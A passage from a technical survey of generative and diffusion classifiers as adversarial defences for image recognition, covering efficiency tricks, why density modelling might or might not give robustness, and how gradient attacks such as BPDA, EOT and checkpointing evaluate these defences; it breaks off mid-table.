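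They then tried using fewer noise levels, either by keeping only the least noisy ones or by choosing levels at even intervals. In tests on 100 CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy hardly changed in both cases, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell substantially. They attribute the drop to the error over a few levels no longer following the log-likelihood closely. Clean accuracy alone isn't enough to judge whether a version of the classifier that needs less computation is still a good defence.

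In the certification paper, Chen and colleagues, largely the same group, instead attribute the failure of the shorter lists to error estimates that varied too much. They fixed this by giving every class the same noisy image at each level, and could then use as few as 8 levels on CIFAR-10 without losing clean accuracy.

Sharing noise between classes matters most when the classifier has few draws to average. The earlier paper reported that it improved neither accuracy nor robustness, but that test averaged over the full list of levels, which already gave a fairly precise estimate.

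The result with 8 levels is for clean images, so it does not show how few levels are enough under attack. Using 100 levels instead of 1,000 lowered the certified accuracy, a guaranteed minimum, by about three points. Gauss quadrature, a more sophisticated rule for choosing and weighting the levels, changed neither clean nor certified accuracy. Approximating the integral by a sum is therefore probably not what limits the classifier.

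### Discarding unlikely classes

Most classes are poor matches for a given image, and a few noise draws are often enough to rule them out. Li and colleagues therefore evaluated classes in two stages. For the pet photographs, which cover 37 breeds, they first gave every breed 25 draws, then gave the five with the smallest average error 225 more draws each. This takes 37 × 25 + 5 × 225 = 2,050 function evaluations, compared with 9,250 if every breed had received 250 draws.

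Li and colleagues also considered an upper confidence bound algorithm, which keeps shifting computation towards the most promising classes. It relies on the false assumption that the errors have the same distribution at every noise level. The simpler two-stage method worked just as well.

The second stage justifies its extra computation. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, by Chen and colleagues at Purdue University, applied the same two stages to 100 ImageNet classes with DiT. The second stage raised accuracy by four points and increased computation by 45%. Giving all 100 classes 250 draws would have taken about seven times as much computation as the two stages together.

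The certification paper's version, called sift-and-refine, adapts the number of surviving classes to the image:

1. At one noise level, compute the error for every remaining class.
2. Find the smallest error, and drop every class whose error exceeds it by more than a fixed threshold.
3. Repeat these two steps at a few more noise levels.
4. Start the count again for the surviving classes, add up their errors over a longer list of levels, and choose the smallest total.

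As with Clark and Jaini's method, difficult images take longer. Certification benefits greatly because it classifies many noisy copies of each image. On one RTX 3090, sift-and-refine cut the time to certify an ImageNet image thirtyfold, from about 3,000,000 seconds to 100,000, or a little over a day. The paper's introduction claims a 1,000-fold reduction on ImageNet for its techniques combined, which is hard to reconcile with these timings even after including the tenfold reduction from using fewer noise levels.

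The same paper also tested 16 fixed schedules for ImageNet. The most accurate, at 59.18%, tests all 1,000 classes at 2 noise levels and keeps the best 500. It then tests those at 3 more levels and keeps 80, tests the 80 at another 10 and keeps 40, and tests the last 40 at another 35. This takes 5,700 function evaluations instead of 50,000. The schedule with the most evaluations, 8,000, reached only 56.05% accuracy, and the one with the fewest, 4,060, reached 54.69%. How the computation is divided seems to matter more than the total. However, the comparison doesn't include a classifier that keeps all the classes, so the accuracy lost by discarding them is unknown.

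In every method of this kind, later stages cannot recover the correct class once the classifier has dropped it. This could matter more under attack than on clean images, because the early stages use few noise levels, and Chen and colleagues saw robust accuracy fall in that setting.

### One run for all classes

With the multi-head network, the number of runs needed no longer depends on the number of classes. An ordinary denoiser for colour images outputs three numbers per pixel, the predicted noise in red, green and blue. Chen and colleagues changed the last layer to output three numbers per pixel for every class, or 30 per pixel on CIFAR-10. One run on a noisy image then gives the predictions under all ten labels.

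Trained in the usual way, this network classified only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, although by standard measures it modelled images about as well as the ordinary network. The two networks had almost identical training and validation losses, and their generated images had almost the same FID scores (3.14 and 3.13).

The problem with the multi-head network was that its ten predictions were nearly the same. Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between its predictions for different labels, where 1 means the same direction, and found values above 0.98. In an ordinary network, the label is an input and can affect which features the network extracts from the noisy image. The multi-head network extracts one set of features for all the labels, and only its last layer distinguishes the classes. Because the predictions are so similar, their denoising errors are too, and small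 inaccuracies decide the label.

Two attempted repairs failed. Exaggerating the difference between the predictions with and without a label, a common technique in image generation, did not help. Training with cross-entropy, as for an ordinary classifier, raised clean accuracy but left the network with no robustness.

Distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, worked. For each noisy training image, an ordinary class-conditional model predicts the noise once under each of the ten labels, and the multi-head network learns to match all ten predictions. Even the nine outputs for the wrong labels therefore have a target on every image. The distilled network needs one run per noise level instead of ten, and it reduced the time for the full defence from 9.86 to 1.43 seconds.

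The multi-head network is less robust, although Chen and colleagues say that accuracy and robustness "remain intact". Clean accuracy rose from 88.18% to 89.85%, but robust accuracy fell from 80.07% to 75.67% under the ℓ∞ threat model at 8/255 and from 84.76% to 82.03% under the ℓ2 threat model at 0.5. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that the network does slightly worse and suggest that the distillation may be at fault because it gives every label equal weight, however unlikely it is for the image.

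The method also requires further training, whereas one attraction of diffusion classifiers is that they need none. Distillation on ImageNet would require 1,000 predictions from the ordinary model for every noisy training image. To avoid this extra training, the certification paper introduces sift-and-refine instead of using the multi-head approach.

### Faster generative classifiers

Chen and colleagues suggested that diffusion models that generate images in very few steps could reduce the number of noise levels, but later results are discouraging.

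The certification paper examined consistency models, which can generate an image in one or a few steps. These models determine an image's class while it is still very noisy and mostly refine details afterwards. Their predictions for different classes are too similar to compare at low noise levels and inaccurate at high ones. MeanFlow, another fast generator, classified poorly in the Purdue tests and used slightly more computation than DiT for the same 25 noisy samples per class.

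The Purdue paper's own proposal replaces the diffusion model with a visual autoregressive (VAR) model. This model first turns an image into 680 discrete tokens, arranged in grids from very coarse to fine. The network predicts each grid from the label and the coarser grids before it. The probability of the image under a label is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(x\mid y) = \prod_k p(r_k \mid r_1,\dots,r_{k-1}, y),$$

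where $r_k$ is the $k$-th grid. Since the classifier already has all the tokens, one run of the network per label gives this probability. The calculation needs no noise draws, and it gives the model's actual likelihood for the tokens instead of a lower bound.

The basic version reached only 83.30% accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes, partly because the tokens are unstable. When Chen and colleagues added a little noise to an image's features before converting them to tokens, 69% of the tokens changed, though the reconstructed picture looked the same. Combining the likelihoods of several such noisy versions raised accuracy to 88.26%. Fine-tuning the model to raise the likelihood under the correct label and lower it under wrong ones reached 88.68% without combining noisy versions.

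The final classifier, A-VARC+, combines both improvements with early discarding. It uses the coarsest six grids to reduce 100 classes to 10, the full set of tokens to reduce those to 3, and three noisy versions to choose among the remaining 3. The coarse grids require little computation because they contain few tokens (the first five have only 55 in total), but they are often enough to tell a fish from a hen. The table gives the computation per image in GFLOPs, or billions of arithmetic operations.

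| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | GFLOPs per image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.44 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.20 | 16.9 |
| A-VARC+ | 89.32 | 4,649 |
| Basic autoregressive classifier | 83.30 | 14,105 |
| Diffusion classifier, 25 draws per class | 86.32 | 286,288 |
| Diffusion classifier, two stages | 90.30 | 415,056 |

A-VARC+ uses 89 times less computation than the two-stage diffusion classifier but is about one point less accurate. It still uses 275 times more computation than ViT-B/16, which is nearly five points more accurate.

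A generative classifier that needs less computation than a diffusion model, such as A-VARC+, may lack the robustness that makes diffusion classifiers interesting as defences. The Purdue comparison tested unfamiliar kinds of images, not adversarial attacks. On sketches of ImageNet objects, the diffusion classifier got 53.7% right, while A-VARC+ got only 34.0%, less than ResNet-18.

In *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, Mei, Dong and Xu (2025) argue that existing diffusion defences need too much computation to test fully under strong attacks, and that much of that computation comes from using networks built to produce high-quality images. Their classifier only has to produce a recognisable code for the class.

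Each class gets a fixed "image label", a pattern of random pixel values made orthogonal to every other class's pattern. The network learns to transform a photograph into the pattern for its class through a short diffusion process. During training, the intermediate images are mixtures of the photograph, the pattern and some noise. To classify a new photograph, the network runs a few steps starting from that photograph, and the predicted class is the one whose pattern is closest to the result. An extra training loss pushes the result away from the nearest wrong pattern.

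The number of network runs no longer depends on the number of classes. Because the patterns are much simpler than photographs, Mei and colleagues could shrink the network from 237 million parameters to 9.4 million and use only a few steps. Classifying an image takes 27 GFLOPs, compared with 14,260 for DiffPure and 1.12 for ResNet-18. They report that their method is more robust than both diffusion-based defences and ordinary convolutional networks.

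However, Mei and colleagues' classifier learns a direct mapping from images to class codes, much as a discriminative classifier does, so it is not a diffusion classifier in the sense used so far. If it is robust, the reason cannot be that it models the density of images well.

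## Why an accurate model of the data should resist attack

The usual explanation for the robustness of diffusion classifiers is that a diffusion model estimates the density of images accurately. Chen and colleagues propose this hypothesis in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, arguing that a diffusion model learns a density over all of image space, so its class probabilities should stay accurate on images an attacker has altered. The idea is older than diffusion classifiers, and researchers had already tested it on several other kinds of generative classifier.

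### Why irrelevant changes cancel

To turn label $a$ into label $b$, an attacker has to lower the log-odds of $a$ over $b$. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes these log-odds equal to $\log p(x\mid a) - \log p(x\mid b)$. Their gradient is therefore the difference between the scores of the two classes:

$$\nabla_x \log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)} = \nabla_x\log p(x\mid a) - \nabla_x\log p(x\mid b).$$

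Unequal priors would only add a constant, which has no gradient.

Suppose an attacker adds a faint, regular grain to a photograph of a ship. Real photographs rarely have such a grain, so the image becomes less probable as a ship, perhaps much less. But it also becomes less probable as a frog, and if both log-densities fall by the same amount, the log-odds do not change. Nothing in an ordinary classifier ensures that the effects on the two classes cancel in this way. The training photographs do not contain the grain, so training hardly constrains the weight the network gives it. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that thousands of such small weights add up to a large change in the output.

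An attacker can fool an exact model only by changing features that really differ between the classes. Croce and colleagues chose the standard budgets so that no permitted change should alter the true label. Attacks within these budgets should therefore make an exact model misclassify few images.

Attacked images may lie where the density of every class is practically zero, which would leave the log-odds as a ratio of two numbers close to zero. Diffusion models address this problem by adding Gaussian noise, which spreads each class's density over the whole of image space. At noise level $\sigma$, the difference between two classes' scores is the difference between two denoised versions of the same noisy image, divided by $\sigma^2$. The network also trains on inputs that are further from real photographs than any permitted attack. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 8/255$ has about the same Euclidean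 length as the largest change allowed under the ℓ∞ threat model, and training uses far more noise than that. However, the training noise points in random directions, while an attacker chooses the direction.

A real diffusion classifier computes its log-odds from denoising errors, whose gradient matches the score difference only if the denoiser is perfect. Chen and colleagues derive the gradient of the denoising error for any network. Let $e_y = \|\hat\varepsilon_y-\varepsilon\|^2$ be the error under label $y$ for one noise draw. Subtracting their formula for label $a$ from the one for label $b$ gives

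$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[e_b - e_a] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,(e_b - e_a)\big] + \frac{2}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\varepsilon_b-\hat\varepsilon_a\big].$$

Both terms contain only differences between the labels. Where the network makes the same prediction for a pixel under both labels, its error on that pixel drops out, however large it is. The network can therefore denoise poorly in many respects and still give the right gradient, if it makes the same mistakes under every label.

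### The "optimal" diffusion classifier

Chen and colleagues support their hypothesis with a theorem about the best possible diffusion model. Let $S$ be a finite set of labelled images, and let $S_y$ contain those with label $y$. Given a noisy image $x_\sigma$ and the label $y$, the denoiser with the lowest error on $S$ returns a weighted average of the images in $S_y$:

$$\hat x_y = \sum_{x_i\in S_y} s_i\,x_i,\qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x_\sigma-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{x_j\in S_y}\exp\left(-\|x_\sigma-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}.$$

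The weight $s_i$ is the probability that $x_\sigma$ is a noisy version of the stored image $x_i$. With this denoiser, the classifier's logit for label $y$ becomes

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,\sigma}\left[\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\|x-\hat x_y\|^2\right].$$

At low noise, nearly all the weight falls on the stored image closest to the input. As the noise increases, $\hat x_y$ approaches the class average. The factor $1/\sigma^2$ gives low noise levels more influence, so the classifier is a soft version of the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an input the label of the most similar stored image.

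This classifier kept 100% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at both standard limits, ℓ∞ at 8/255 and ℓ2 at 0.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that the result validates their hypothesis and attribute the much lower robustness of trained diffusion classifiers to imperfect models.

But the optimal model is defined as the one with the lowest error on the training set *and the test set*, so $S$ contains every clean test image with its correct label. Under the ℓ∞ limit, an attacked copy is at most a Euclidean distance of 1.74 from its original. If only the nearest stored image counted, the attack could succeed only when an image of another class was within twice that distance, 3.48, of the original. The perfect score suggests that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are rarely that close together.

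So the result shows that some classifier can withstand these attacks on these images. It is weak evidence that a good density estimate makes a classifier robust, because a lookup table containing the answers would perform as well. The density behind the optimal classifier is also an inaccurate model of photographs, because it consists of spikes at the stored images. A generator built on it could only reproduce those images.

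A nearest-neighbour rule performs much worse when it doesn't have the test images. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) included one as a baseline on handwritten digits. It classified 96.9% of clean digits correctly, but only 53% under attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 1.5 and 22% under attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. These limits are much larger than the usual ones for CIFAR-10, so the figures are not directly comparable with the perfect score.

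Chen and colleagues also found that the trained network's denoising error on adversarial examples was much larger than the optimal model's. They suggest that a better conditional diffusion model would help. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because the optimal model stores the original images and the trained network was not trained on them. A network that reached the minimum error on its training set would become a nearest-neighbour rule over the training images, so lower training error does not necessarily make a better classifier.

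### An example with 101 numbers

The two-class example from the earlier sections, with one informative number and 100 uninformative ones, shows when the cancellation works and when it fails. Every number has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the uninformative ones have mean 0 in both classes. The input is again 0.2 in the informative number and 0 in the others, which gives log-odds of 1.6 in favour of the class at +1.

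Suppose the attacker can change every number by up to 0.05. Under the exact model, the log-odds are 8 times the informative number, so lowering that number by 0.05 lowers the log-odds by 0.4. The other 100 numbers contribute equally to both scores, so changing them doesn't affect the log-odds. The log-odds fall from 1.6 to 1.2, and the label stays the same.

Suppose a linear classifier has the correct weight of 8 on the informative number and a stray weight of 0.3 on each of the others. It gives the same log-odds on the clean input, because the other numbers are all 0. When the attacker lowers all 101 numbers by 0.05, the stray weights reduce the log-odds by a further $100 \times 0.3 \times 0.05 = 1.5$, to −0.3, and the label changes.

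A generative classifier can have the same flaw. Suppose its model puts the two class means 0.075 apart in each uninformative number, at −0.0375 and +0.0375, although both should be 0. The difference between its class scores is then $0.075/0.5^2 = 0.3$ in each of those numbers. The classifier has the same weights as the flawed linear one, so the same attack defeats it. Robustness therefore depends on how accurately the model captures the difference between the class scores, and modelling the density gives no protection in itself.

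Errors of this kind are hard to notice, and they do more harm in larger images. Suppose an input has 3,072 numbers, as a CIFAR-10 image does, and 3,071 of them are uninformative. If the model puts the class means only 0.0125 apart in each of those, the stray weights are 0.05. The table gives the two models' percentage accuracy on inputs drawn from the two classes.

| Model | Clean inputs | Each number changed by up to 0.05 |
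|---|---|---|
| Exact | 97.7 | 97.1 |
| Class means wrongly 0.0125 apart | 97.1 | 49 |

The error roughly halves accuracy under attack but lowers clean accuracy by little more than half a percentage point. It is even harder to detect from the model's average log-likelihood, which falls by only 0.24 from about −2,230. Even a well-designed model could make such an error, because estimating each class mean from 3,200 training examples would typically leave gaps of about this size.

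### Early success on handwritten digits

Schott and colleagues built one of the most robust generative classifiers before diffusion models. They called it analysis by synthesis, or ABS. It uses variational autoencoders (VAEs), generative models in which a decoder network turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Like a diffusion model, a VAE gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Schott and colleagues trained one VAE for each digit, and ABS classifies an image as follows:

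1. For each digit, decode 8,000 random codes and keep the one that fits the image best.
2. Improve that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Compute the likelihood bound, which depends mainly on the squared distance between the input and the decoded image.
4. Choose the digit with the highest bound.

VAEs normally use a second network, the encoder, to find the code. An attacker could have fooled the encoder, so Schott and colleagues replaced it with this search at test time.

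ABS resembles the optimal diffusion classifier, except that it compares the input with images its decoders can produce instead of with stored ones. A change of Euclidean length $r$ can raise the distance to the best image of the correct digit and lower the distance to the best image of a wrong digit by at most $r$ each. Schott and colleagues used these limits to compute a radius for each test digit within which no attack can change the label. The radius averaged 0.69, assuming the search always finds the best code.

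They then ran many different attacks and counted a digit as robust only if every applicable attack failed. Their comparison included the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Some versions in the table first round each pixel to black or white. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ2 at 1.5 | ℓ∞ at 0.3 | 12 pixels changed freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
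| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 98.5 | 3 | 64 | 38 |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| ABS | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| ABS with rounding | 99.0 | 39 | 77 | 82 |

The adversarially trained network is strong only against the kind of attack used in its training. Plain ABS, which was trained without attacks, does far better under two of the three threat models. It fails under the ℓ∞ limit, perhaps because that limit is so loose. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 8.4, more than five times the ℓ2 limit. With rounding, ABS reaches 77% accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit, but rounding alone raises an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64%, so the generative model probably accounts for only part of ABS's result.

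The changes that did fool ABS support the score argument better than the accuracies do. Many of the altered digits looked like something between the original digit and the wrong one, as we would expect from the argument if the attacker had to change features that distinguish the two.

Two problems limit what one can conclude from ABS. First, its search prevents an attacker from computing gradients normally, and Schott and colleagues concede that this may give it an unfair advantage. They tried to compensate with attacks that need no gradients, and with one designed for ABS that moves the image towards the best decoded image of a wrong digit. Second, ABS does not scale. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of clean images correctly.

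### Noisy scores under attack

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, tested related classifiers that need much less computation. These "deep Bayes" classifiers also use VAEs but estimate the image's likelihood under each label by sampling ten random codes instead of running a long search. The most robust version generates both the image and its label from the same code.

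On MNIST, this version kept 29.7% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, far below the 88% that the adversarially trained network kept in Schott and colleagues' tests. Two of the purely generative versions classified fewer than half of the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and none worked well enough for a full test on that dataset. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma therefore used only its images of aeroplanes and frogs. On these, the best version kept 83.9% accuracy at a limit of 0.05, but the test included only images that every model had classified correctly before the attack.

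For all ten classes, they applied the generative classifier to features from a middle layer of an ordinary network. This raised clean accuracy to about 90%, and the combination was more robust than the ordinary network alone. However, this classifier models the density of another network's features, not of images, so it tests the hypothesis less directly.

They also checked whether misleading gradients had made the classifiers look more robust than they were. An attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs was less effective than PGD, leaving the best version with 79.0% accuracy on MNIST. They took this as evidence that the gradients were reliable, but it shows only that PGD beat one alternative. Another attack could still beat both.

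Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that they circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, including deep Bayes. In the deep Bayes implementation, each score combines four terms: how well the decoded image fits, how well the decoded label fits, and two terms for the probability of the latent code. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that some terms mattered more than others, and that attacking just one might be enough.

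Giving PGD more steps and more random codes did not help. Trying a few thousand random changes per image did reduce accuracy on MNIST to below 50%, although random changes are normally among the weakest attacks. This worked because scores based on ten codes were very noisy. The classifier mislabelled even an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier mislabelled it by chance. Using more codes would fix this but would require more computation.

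Tramèr and colleagues stress that their attacks show that the defenses were inadequately tested and do not prove the underlying techniques worthless. The density argument assumes accurate scores, so it survives the breaking of a deep Bayes classifier, but the attack shows that random errors in the scores can make a generative classifier fail even if its model is good. Diffusion classifiers also estimate their scores from random draws, though using the same noise for every label removes much of the error.

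### Why photographs are harder

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, challenge the argument directly. They prove that a generative classifier can be almost perfect by the usual measures and still fail on nearly half of its inputs under small changes. Their construction works in any sufficiently high dimension. Here it is with 3,072 numbers and proportions chosen for illustration:

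- In class A, 99.9% of the inputs lie in a thin shell, at a distance between 1 and 1.01 from the centre. The other 0.1% fill the ball inside it.
- In class B, one input in a million lies in that inner ball. The rest lie far away, at a distance between 2 and 3.
- The model describes class B exactly, but spreads class A evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.01.

In so many dimensions, a ball of radius 1 fills only about one part in $2\times10^{13}$ of a ball of radius 1.01. The model therefore places almost none of class A in the inner ball. For an input there, the true odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of class A, but the model's odds are about 20 million to 1 in favour of class B. An attacker can move almost any input of class A into the inner ball with a change of length at most 0.01. The model's density does not fall along the way, so checking for improbable inputs would not reveal the attack.

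The model is still excellent on average, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution (the average difference between their log-probabilities) of only about 0.01. The inner ball barely affects this average because so few inputs fall there naturally, yet an attacker can reach it from almost anywhere in class A. This artificial example does not show that trained models fail in this way, but it rules out any general guarantee based only on how closely a model matches the data on average.

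Fetaya and colleagues also explain why training does so little to teach a model the differences between classes. In a dataset with $C$ equally common classes, a model that ignores the labels completely loses at most $\log C$ of log-likelihood per image. For ten classes this is 3.3 bits, while their models need roughly 10,800 bits to describe a CIFAR-10 image. Training to maximise likelihood therefore rewards a small improvement in modelling background texture as much as learning everything about the label. Chen and colleagues' multi-head diffusion model is an example, as it modelled images well but classified them poorly before distillation.

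To test real models, Fetaya and colleagues used flow models, which are chains of invertible functions that give the exact likelihood of an image. Trained only to maximize likelihood, their model reached 56.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding a classification loss raised this to 83.2% but made the likelihood slightly worse.

Their defence could reject an image as unreal if its likelihood was too low, so an attack had to change the label and avoid rejection. The boundary attack, which needs no gradients, was the most successful. It starts from an image of another class and moves towards the original while keeping the wrong label. When they adapted it to avoid rejection, it succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image they attacked, with changes of Euclidean length at most 0.13, about a quarter of the standard limit. On MNIST, the adapted attack never succeeded. This result depends on the option to reject,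 however, because a gradient attack changed the label of every digit when rejection did not count.

To find the reason for this contrast, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes. On MNIST, a blend of two digits resembled neither, and its likelihood under the model fell sharply. Only 0.5% of the 1,487 pairs stayed above the rejection threshold all the way from one digit to the other. On CIFAR-10, all 1,179 pairs stayed above the threshold, and the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real photographs, so the model had not learned that few real images lie between two classes.

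They then placed MNIST digits on backgrounds from CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits were as easy to classify as before, with 98% accuracy, but the blends again became as likely as real images. Variation unrelated to the class had caused the failure, as the uninformative numbers do in the example above. They report only the blending test for this dataset, so the link to adversarial attacks is indirect.

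Fetaya and colleagues conclude that likelihood-based modelling and robust classification "may fundamentally be at odds". Their evidence comes from flow models, with a check on one autoregressive model. Diffusion models seem to capture the difference between classes much better, since the one that Chen and colleagues used classifies clean CIFAR-10 images accurately without any classification loss. But as the example showed, a classifier can be accurate on clean images and still have stray weights, so this result does not settle whether the conclusion applies to diffusion models.

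### A density model inside an ordinary classifier

JEM, the joint energy-based model that did badly in Croce and Hein's tests, takes a different approach. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) introduced it as a new interpretation of standard classifiers. An ordinary network computes one output $f_y(x)$ for each label, and applies the softmax function to get probabilities. JEM treats the same outputs as a model of images and labels together:

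$$p(x,y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z},\qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the first expression by the second gives back the usual softmax.

An energy is a negative log-density up to a constant, so probable images have low energy. According to *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025), energy-based training gives low energy to the training data and high energy to low-density regions, where adversarial examples lie. But $p(x)$ does not appear in the log-odds of label $a$ over label $b$, which are $f_a(x) - f_b(x)$, as in any ordinary classifier. Adding the same function of $x$ to every output would change the density the model assigns to images without changing any prediction. A good estimate of $p(x)$ can therefore help only indirectly, through the weights that the network uses to compute both the density and the class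 outputs.

In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.90% of clean images correctly, but only 8.20% of images attacked under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and 26.37% under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The plain diffusion classifier scored 35.94% and 76.95% under the same limits. Chen and colleagues point out that the diffusion classifier is also an energy-based model, in which the energy of an image under a label is its denoising error. It differs from JEM in that a class-conditional diffusion model receives the label as an input while it learns to denoise, so its density training directly affects the scores of each class, even if the label accounts for only a tiny part of the loss.

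## How these classifiers are attacked and how a test can mislead

The robust accuracies that Chen and colleagues measured for their plain diffusion classifier are only as reliable as the attack they used. Most strong attacks follow gradients, and the gradients of diffusion models are noisy and take a lot of computation. The measured robust accuracy of several published diffusion-based defences fell by 25 percentage points or more once other researchers computed the gradients properly.

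### From the loss to the pixels

A white-box attacker usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss. For a diffusion classifier with average weighted errors $L_y$ and correct label $y$, this loss is

$$-\log p(y\mid x) = L_y + \log\sum_{y'} e^{-L_{y'}},$$

and its gradient is

$$\sum_{y'\neq y} p(y'\mid x)\left(\nabla_x L_y - \nabla_x L_{y'}\right).$$

Each step of the attack therefore makes the image harder to denoise under the correct label and easier to denoise under the wrong ones. The most probable wrong labels influence each step the most.

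As in ordinary networks, this gradient can vanish when the classifier is almost certain of its answer. The attacker can prevent this by dividing all the errors by a suitable temperature, or by ignoring the probabilities and increasing the difference between $L_y$ and the smallest error among the other labels. The gradient of that difference does not shrink as the classifier becomes more confident.

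The attacker also needs the gradient of each denoising error. For one noise draw, it is

$$\nabla_x\|\hat\varepsilon_y-\varepsilon\|^2 = 2J_y^{\top}(\hat\varepsilon_y-\varepsilon),$$

where $J_y$ contains the derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to the noisy image. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, works backwards through the network's layers and gives this product without computing the whole matrix. It needs the intermediate results of every layer, so it takes much more memory than running the network alone.

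One prediction can take 1,000 runs of the network, and storing the intermediate results of all of them at once could easily exceed the memory of a graphics card. The attacker can avoid this because no run depends on the output of another:

1. Run the network for every label and noise level, keeping only the errors and the noise draws.
2. Compute the class probabilities, which determine how much weight each error's gradient gets.
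3. Repeat the runs one at a time with the same noise, backpropagate through each, and add its weighted gradient to a running total.

This gives the exact gradient for those noise draws and needs only enough memory for one run. Time is a bigger problem. The plain classifier takes 9.76 seconds per image, so each step of this procedure would take about 39 seconds if backpropagation takes twice as long as running the network. An attack with 100 steps on 512 images would then take about three weeks on one graphics card.

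The classifier draws new noise for every prediction, so the gradient varies even for the same image. An image that fools the classifier once may be classified correctly the next time.

Models such as Stable Diffusion compress the image with an encoder, which an attacker can also target. A gradient-based attack must compute gradients through the encoder to reach the pixels. A small change to the pixels could cause a large change in the compressed image, and the diffusion model would then assess the wrong input, however accurate its density estimate is. Schott and colleagues avoided using an encoder for this reason.

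### Obfuscated gradients and their remedies

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described defences that seem robust only because their gradients cannot guide an attack. The gradients may be missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds pixel values. They may vary so much between random draws that a single gradient is of little use, or they may vanish or explode when backpropagated through a long computation. In each case, adversarial examples still exist, but the attack fails to find them.

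**Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)** is a way to attack a defence that contains a step with no useful gradient. The attacker runs the defence unchanged but replaces that step with a simple one when computing gradients. For instance, rounding a pixel to black or white has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. BPDA can treat the rounding as if it left the pixel unchanged, so the gradient passes straight through.

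BPDA fails when the real step responds to small changes differently from its replacement, which can happen even if their outputs are almost the same. The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its derivative ranges from −9 to 11, while the derivative of $x$ is always 1. Similarly, a purified image may look just like the original even if the purifier reacts strongly to certain small changes.

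**Expectation over transformation (EOT)** deals with randomness by averaging the gradient over many noise draws. Suppose the gradient for one pixel has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5 between draws. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and a single draw gives the correct sign 58% of the time. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 81%, and averaging 128 raises it to 99%. The computation needed for each attack step grows in proportion to the number of draws. EOT also cannot correct a systematic error in the gradient, because averaging reduces only random error.

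**The adjoint method** saves memory when a defence consists of many small steps that approximate a differential equation, as in some diffusion models. The attacker gets the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards, without storing the intermediate results. The gradient is exact in theory, but Lee and Kim (2023) note in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that in practice its accuracy depends on how well the numerical solver performs.

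**Gradient checkpointing** saves memory by repeating parts of the computation. For a diffusion purifier, it works as follows:

1. Run the purifier and save the image after each denoising step, but not the results inside the network.
2. Starting from the last step, load the image saved just before it and run that one step again.
3. Backpropagate through the step, discard its intermediate results, and move to the step before it.

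Checkpointing gives the exact gradient if the recomputed steps match the original ones. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, tested it on a purifier with up to 1,500 steps. Memory use stayed constant and the computation took about twice as long. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps.

### Testing diffusion purification again

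The purification defence DiffPure shows how much these methods matter. Its original evaluation on CIFAR-10 used AutoAttack with the adjoint method and gave a robust accuracy of 71.29% at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. That is higher than the 70.90% that Chen and colleagues measured for one of the best adversarially trained networks.

Lee and Kim compared two ways of computing the gradient within the same attack, PGD with EOT. With the adjoint method, DiffPure kept 74.38% robust accuracy. Their method removed the same total amount of noise in fewer steps, which made direct backpropagation possible. Its gradients are approximate, but they reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84%.

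*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) recomputes the purifier one segment at a time, much as checkpointing does. To counter vanishing gradients, it also adds a loss that pushes the partly denoised images away from the corresponding noised ones at many points in the denoising process.

Chen and colleagues used checkpointing with 200 steps of PGD. They measured how much DiffPure's gradients varied and estimated that an attacker should average 640 noise draws per step. To save time, they averaged only 10 and took larger steps.

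Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in earlier checkpointing code and wrote a corrected version. The table shows the main results for DiffPure at 8/255, excluding tests that count an attack as successful if any of several purified copies is misclassified.

| Evaluation | Source of the gradients | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
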